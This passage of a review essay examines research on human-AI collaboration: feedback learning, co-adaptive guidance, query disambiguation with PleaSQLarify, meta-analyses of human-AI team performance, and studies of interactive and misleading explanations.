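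The combined method also worked with some unreliable feedback. In two of the grid worlds, it kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were less reliable than it assumed. Unreliable demonstrations cut its performance to between 38% and 50%. This is a concern for real use because people may be unable to demonstrate a task well, such as driving, even if they can recognise when it is done well.

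This feedback was simulated too. The two studies show what an algorithm could learn if people gave these kinds of feedback and made the kinds of errors the simulations assumed. They do not show whether people can give such feedback, how long it takes them, or whether having more ways to respond makes them feel more in control. The group could investigate these questions with RLHF-Blender (2023), its interface for collecting several types of feedback from people.

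### Accompaniment: choosing when to help

*Learning Contextualized User Preferences for Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Topic Model Refinement* (Sperrle, Schäfer and colleagues, 2021) applies the theory of co-adaptation. El-Assady, a co-author, lists the system under steering because its users change a topic model. But its AI agents learn when to offer help, so it is equally an example of accompaniment.

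The system sorts documents into a tree of topics. It adds them one at a time, placing each in the part of the tree with the most similar vocabulary. Six agents monitor the tree, and each can suggest one kind of change, such as splitting a topic or merging two. Each agent decides when to make its suggestion using simple rules based on measures of the tree's quality and how those measures have changed.

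When a topic becomes less coherent, meaning that its documents have less in common, the splitting agent might propose dividing it. The agent learns to suggest splits in similar circumstances if the analyst accepts, and to hold back if the analyst refuses. Ignored suggestions fade away, so the analyst doesn't have to dismiss them. Each suggestion comes with a preview and a reason in words, and in uncertain cases the agent also gives the evidence against its proposal.

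The rules use only these quality measures, not the subject matter of the documents. A topic that mixes school meals with school buildings may lose as much coherence as one that mixes fishing with defence. An analyst of education policy might want to split only the second, but the splitting agent could not distinguish the two. Sperrle and colleagues concluded that knowledge of the subject would improve the agents.

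The researchers had experts try the interface to assess its usability, and ran three quantitative experiments to test the agents' learning. The agents' rules captured users' preferences in context and still worked on similar collections of documents, so a new user could start with existing rules. These results are evidence that the agents learned, but not that the analysts did, since an analyst who accepted every well-timed suggestion without thinking would also make the agents look successful.

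The group then examined the timing of guidance in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person plays the part of the computer system. For *A Wizard of Oz Study of Guidance Strategies and Dynamics*, Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2024) recruited 24 people, half as "wizards" and half as users. Everyone worked with two different partners, and the study produced 48 observations. The wizards watched the users analyse data and offered help when they saw fit. The set-up occasionally caused a wizard to give misleading help without knowing it, which let the researchers examine how far users trusted the guidance.

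The researchers used these observations to recommend how to build and evaluate guidance systems. The design is good for learning how people choose when to help, which is difficult to specify in advance. It is less good for predicting how well software would do the same job, because a human wizard can often guess what a user is trying to do from general knowledge that the agents of 2021 lacked.

Sperrle-Roth's 2026 dissertation brings this work together. It also presents Lotse, a software library that makes guidance easier to add to other programs, and a second application, for marking up arguments in text. This application adapts the content of its suggestions, whereas the topic-model agents adapt their timing.

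### Grounding: asking what the user meant

People often don't notice that what they ask of a database has several meanings. In *PleaSQLarify*, Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026) cite a collection of 2,459 conversations in which users asked experts to write database queries. Almost a third of the conversations contained a request that the expert had to clarify. Given an ambiguous request, a language model usually writes a query for one meaning without showing the user the others.

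One request from the PleaSQLarify study is "Show all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours." The two-hour length could apply to both kinds of film or only to the comedies. PleaSQLarify uses a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) to write roughly 50 versions of the request in SQL, the standard language for databases. It runs them all on a small database, groups those that return similar results, and finds the parts of the queries that distinguish the groups. It then asks the user whether to include one of these parts, removes the versions that don't fit the answer, and repeats the process.

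The system asks the question that should remove the most uncertainty, measured as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each remaining meaning. The expected gain from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the possible answers. With eight equally likely meanings, the entropy is 3 bits. A question that divides them four and four leaves 2 bits whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one meaning from the other seven gains only about 0.54 bits on average, because the more likely answer rules out only one meaning. This applies El-Assady's principle of minimal feedback for maximal gain by measuring the gain in bits.

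Chan and colleagues first tested the method on a set of deliberately ambiguous requests, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. The method often took no more than three to five questions to narrow the candidates to queries with the same effect, while simpler ways of choosing questions could take many more.

Twelve computer science graduate students and professionals then tried the full system in sessions of up to an hour. All knew some SQL, which they needed because the questions consist of pieces of SQL. For each of five ambiguous requests, they said what they took it to mean, explored the alternatives and tried to reach the query they wanted. They completed 84.4% of the subtasks, counting partial solutions. Nobody did the tasks with an ordinary chatbot, so participants compared the two from past experience. On seven-point scales, they gave PleaSQLarify 5.9 for helping them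 recognise other meanings and 5.5 for their sense of control, but one felt that they were "validating more, rather than being in control".

Four participants said they had not noticed an ambiguity until they saw the alternatives. One of them realised that "lasting two hours" might mean exactly two hours or longer. Five of the twelve found a query they considered more useful than the one they had planned. Such changes of mind are close to what El-Assady means by augmentation.

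But seven of the twelve also failed at least once to find the meaning they had started with, and settled on another after the researchers prompted them to consider alternatives. They were satisfied with the result, but it is unclear whether they had learned something or had settled for what was available. The system can only ask about meanings that appear among its original 50 or so queries, so users cannot reach the right one if the language model never produces it. RELIC has a similar weakness, because both tools look for uncertainty in a model's repeated answers and cannot reveal what all of those answers get wrong or leave out.

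PleaSQLarify also keeps a visible list of the user's decisions and lets the user undo each one. This feature best fits El-Assady's definition of grounding, because a colleague could see from the list how a vague request became a precise query. The study did not test whether a colleague would understand the list.

### What the augmentation claim still needs

High usability ratings are useful to designers, but people can enjoy a tool that does not improve their work. The insights that PleaSQLarify's users reported are better evidence, because they concern particular requests the users had misread or not thought through. But they do not show that people reach the right query more often with the system than with a chatbot that asks them to clarify in ordinary language. The scores in the feedback experiments do measure performance, but only that of a simulated agent.

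To support the claim that people and AI do better together, a study has to compare the team with the person alone and the AI alone. For RELIC, researchers could plant errors in a set of biographies and have one group check them with the tool and another without it. A program could edit the same texts by deleting every claim below a fixed consistency score. Two participants in the RELIC study asked for this kind of automatic editing. If the program's versions were as accurate as those of the people using RELIC, human checking would add no accuracy, although El-Assady could still want a journalist to be responsible for the text.

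Showing that people's understanding lasts would take a further test some weeks later, without the tool. People who had learned from RELIC how language models go wrong would look up a birth year even when nothing on the screen prompted them to, while those who had learned only to respond to the coloured bars would probably accept it without checking.

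## Independent experiments on teams and interactive explanations

El-Assady's claim that human-AI teams can solve harder problems than either partner alone sets a high standard. To meet it, a team needs complementary performance, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this by comparing errors:

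error(team) < min(error(person), error(AI))

The definition applies to a particular task, dataset and way of working together, so the same set-up can succeed on one task and fail on another. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example in which researchers asked people to detect fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds, with advice from an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks.

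| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the reviews, the AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was more accurate than the team. With the birds, the team was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Both results would have looked like successes in a study that only compared people with and without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

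### The average results

In a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that they could combine results measured on different scales. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

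Teams did worse than the better partner when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). There were only 34 results for creation tasks, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Teams did better than the stronger partner when that was the person (g = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (g = −0.54). Whether the AI explained its advice or displayed its confidence had no significant effect.

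Most of these experiments used older AI systems that classified things, and Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI, which produces text and images, would make better teams possible. They tested this in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of 420 newer papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). *Confirmation bias* (2025) had pointed out that the 2022 and 2023 studies in the first meta-analysis showed no overall gain or loss. This could have meant that teams were catching up, but the newer result makes that less likely.

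*AutoAnalysis* is not a fully independent replication. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so most cannot test El-Assady's claim. The results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular use.

The claim about "harder problems", taken literally, also covers more than the 2024 meta-analysis tested. The meta-analysis included only tasks that the human and the AI could each attempt alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may be possible only for the two together. The averages are therefore evidence against a general promise of better results, but they do not rule out that teams can do things neither partner could do before.

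### Finding the moments when a person can help

El-Assady's principle of minimal feedback for maximal gain assumes that a system can identify where a person's help would be useful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption with more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time.

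A program then chose between the human answer and the AI's, based on how confident each was. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a program that chose the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached almost 78%. The program they used achieved almost none of this gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Agreement among 20 answers from the model, a measure close to RELIC's method, was a worse guide than the model's stated confidence.

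Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, and did not get significantly better at questions the AI got wrong. Newer models may be better at estimating their own uncertainty, in which case El-Assady's principle would work better with them.

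Some teams do beat both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions with advice from a language model and a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes. This is good evidence for the performance argument but weaker evidence for El-Assady's kind of system, because pooling diagnoses does not require people and AI to explain anything to each other or adapt.

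### Adding controls and conversation

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) provides the clearest support for El-Assady's other claim, that interactive explanations are better than static ones. In the study, 120 people saw how three image classifiers explained their decisions. The classifiers gave identical answers for the test images, so participants had to use the explanations to judge which would be most accurate on new ones. Half then discussed an explanation with what they believed was a dialogue system, while the others read about it for 15 minutes.

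The conversation led to measurable gains in understanding, not just higher ratings. With one explanation method, LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38% to 53% after the conversation, but only from 37% to 40% after reading. With another, Grad-CAM, it rose from 82% to 92% after the conversation and fell from 81% to 79% after reading. Guessing would have given about 33%.

However, the "dialogue system" was a human expert. Many of the participants' questions were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is, and the readers had nobody to ask. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of conversation from that of extra information, which a good written introduction might also have provided. Zhang and colleagues also chose images for which the better classifiers gave more sensible explanations, so the result shows that conversation can help people use an informative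 explanation, but not that it protects them from a misleading one.

The other main study, *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), provides less evidence about understanding. In it, 24 participants tried mock-up explanations of a program that identifies birds. Each person saw static versions and three kinds of interactive version: sliders that hid less important details, labels that appeared under the cursor, and menus for editing the bird to see how the prediction changed. Participants preferred the labels to the static version, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions.

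Half of the participants found the editing menus overwhelming because six two-way choices gave 64 possible birds. But six people used the menus to clear up their confusion about a static explanation. This gives some support to Sevastjanova and El-Assady's suggestion that users should explore contrasts, provided the system limits how many they face at once.

Interaction can also make information harder to use. In *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026), 112 people answered questions about a treatment timeline. They understood a redesigned static version better than an interactive one, and answered each question in about 26 seconds instead of 32. The finding matters for El-Assady's approach, which relies heavily on interactive graphics, although the timeline did not explain an AI model.

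### When explanations persuade people too well

The strongest evidence against interactive explanations comes from *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025). In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations, while the others could explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three kinds of chat.

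| Explanations | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with set questions | 89% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat adapted to the user's criteria | 85% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Chat with a language model | 89% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, but accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone. The language-model chat was the most flexible, but people who used it were the least likely to keep a correct answer. They also understood significantly less about which features influenced the AI's output than people with the other explanations. The abstract reports that chat improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but the experiment's statistical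 test found no significant improvement. He and colleagues suspect that easy access to explanations gave people an illusion of understanding.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem with a new interface for checking the work of AI agents. The interface made people more confident without clearly making them more accurate, and their confidence rose most when they accepted a faulty result.

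Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested what happens when an AI gives correct advice with a wrong explanation. They asked 160 people, in four equal groups, to identify the architectural styles of buildings. The AI's answers were always correct, but its wrong explanations described features of another style, so someone could recognise an Art Nouveau building for the wrong reasons.

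People scored 92.5% with correct explanations, 87.9% with no explanations and 86.0% with wrong ones. The difference between correct and wrong explanations was statistically significant. Because the AI was always right, copying its answers would have given a perfect score, so even correct explanations did not produce complementary performance. When people later worked without AI, those who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5% and those who had seen wrong ones scored 63.3%. This difference was not statistically significant, so it only weakly supports the abstract's statement that wrong explanations damaged people's later performance. But people who had seen wrong explanations were significantly worse at describing the styles than those who had seen only the AI's answers.

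None of these experiments tested co-adaptation between a person and an AI, so El-Assady's most distinctive idea about explanations remains largely untested. Panigrahi and colleagues added controls. The adapted chat from He and colleagues steered people towards the features they had named as important, but did not learn from them over time. Zhang and colleagues came closest, although the partner who adapted was a human expert. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) studied whether people's trust changes when they believe that a system is learning from them, but the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes explanations that change with users' feedback, but it is a position paper with no experiment.

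### What stronger AI changes

Holter and El-Assady began their 2024 paper with the premise that full automation "remains out of reach in most real-world applications". This was still a fair description when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

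The agents still can't complete most of the projects, but the premise can no longer be safely assumed for any given project. Freelance projects also come with a brief, so the index is a poorer guide to work in which people work out the question as they go.

Stronger AI weakens the performance argument because people have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a reviewer corrects 20% of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the AI gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, the reviewer corrects 60 and spoils 35, a gain of 25. If it gets 900 right, the same reviewer corrects 20 and spoils 45, a loss of 25. Reviewers could spoil fewer answers by deferring to the AI more often, but they would probably catch fewer mistakes too.

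*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions that can be checked. Where AI is stronger than people, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. The argument is weaker where people know something the AI does not, or where their own wishes decide what counts as correct. For example, even a highly capable model may have to ask the PleaSQLarify user whether the two-hour limit applies to both kinds of film.

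The agency argument still holds, because it never depended on teams being more accurate than AI. If a person must make the decision anyway, the team should be compared with that person working without AI, and both meta-analyses found that people do better with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

However, having the final say is not enough for agency. In He and colleagues' study, people who used the language-model chat formally made every loan decision. But when their initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they gave up their own about nine times out of ten, which left them responsible for mistakes they would not have made alone.

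El-Assady could reply that most experiments tested crude forms of teamwork. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to each partner beforehand. Their average gain over the better partner working alone (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to count as evidence of a real benefit. In the newer meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better than other teams, although those studies may also have differed in other ways.

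Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into smaller parts and asking people about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on difficult reading questions but did not help them detect deception. The reply is therefore reasonable, since how people and AI share a task clearly matters, but it only explains why earlier teams may have failed. The more elaborate interfaces from He and colleagues did not make people significantly more accurate. According to *Confirmation bias*, a 2021 review by Sperrle and others found that most evaluations of human-AI collaboration were small and emphasised qualitative results over measured ones.
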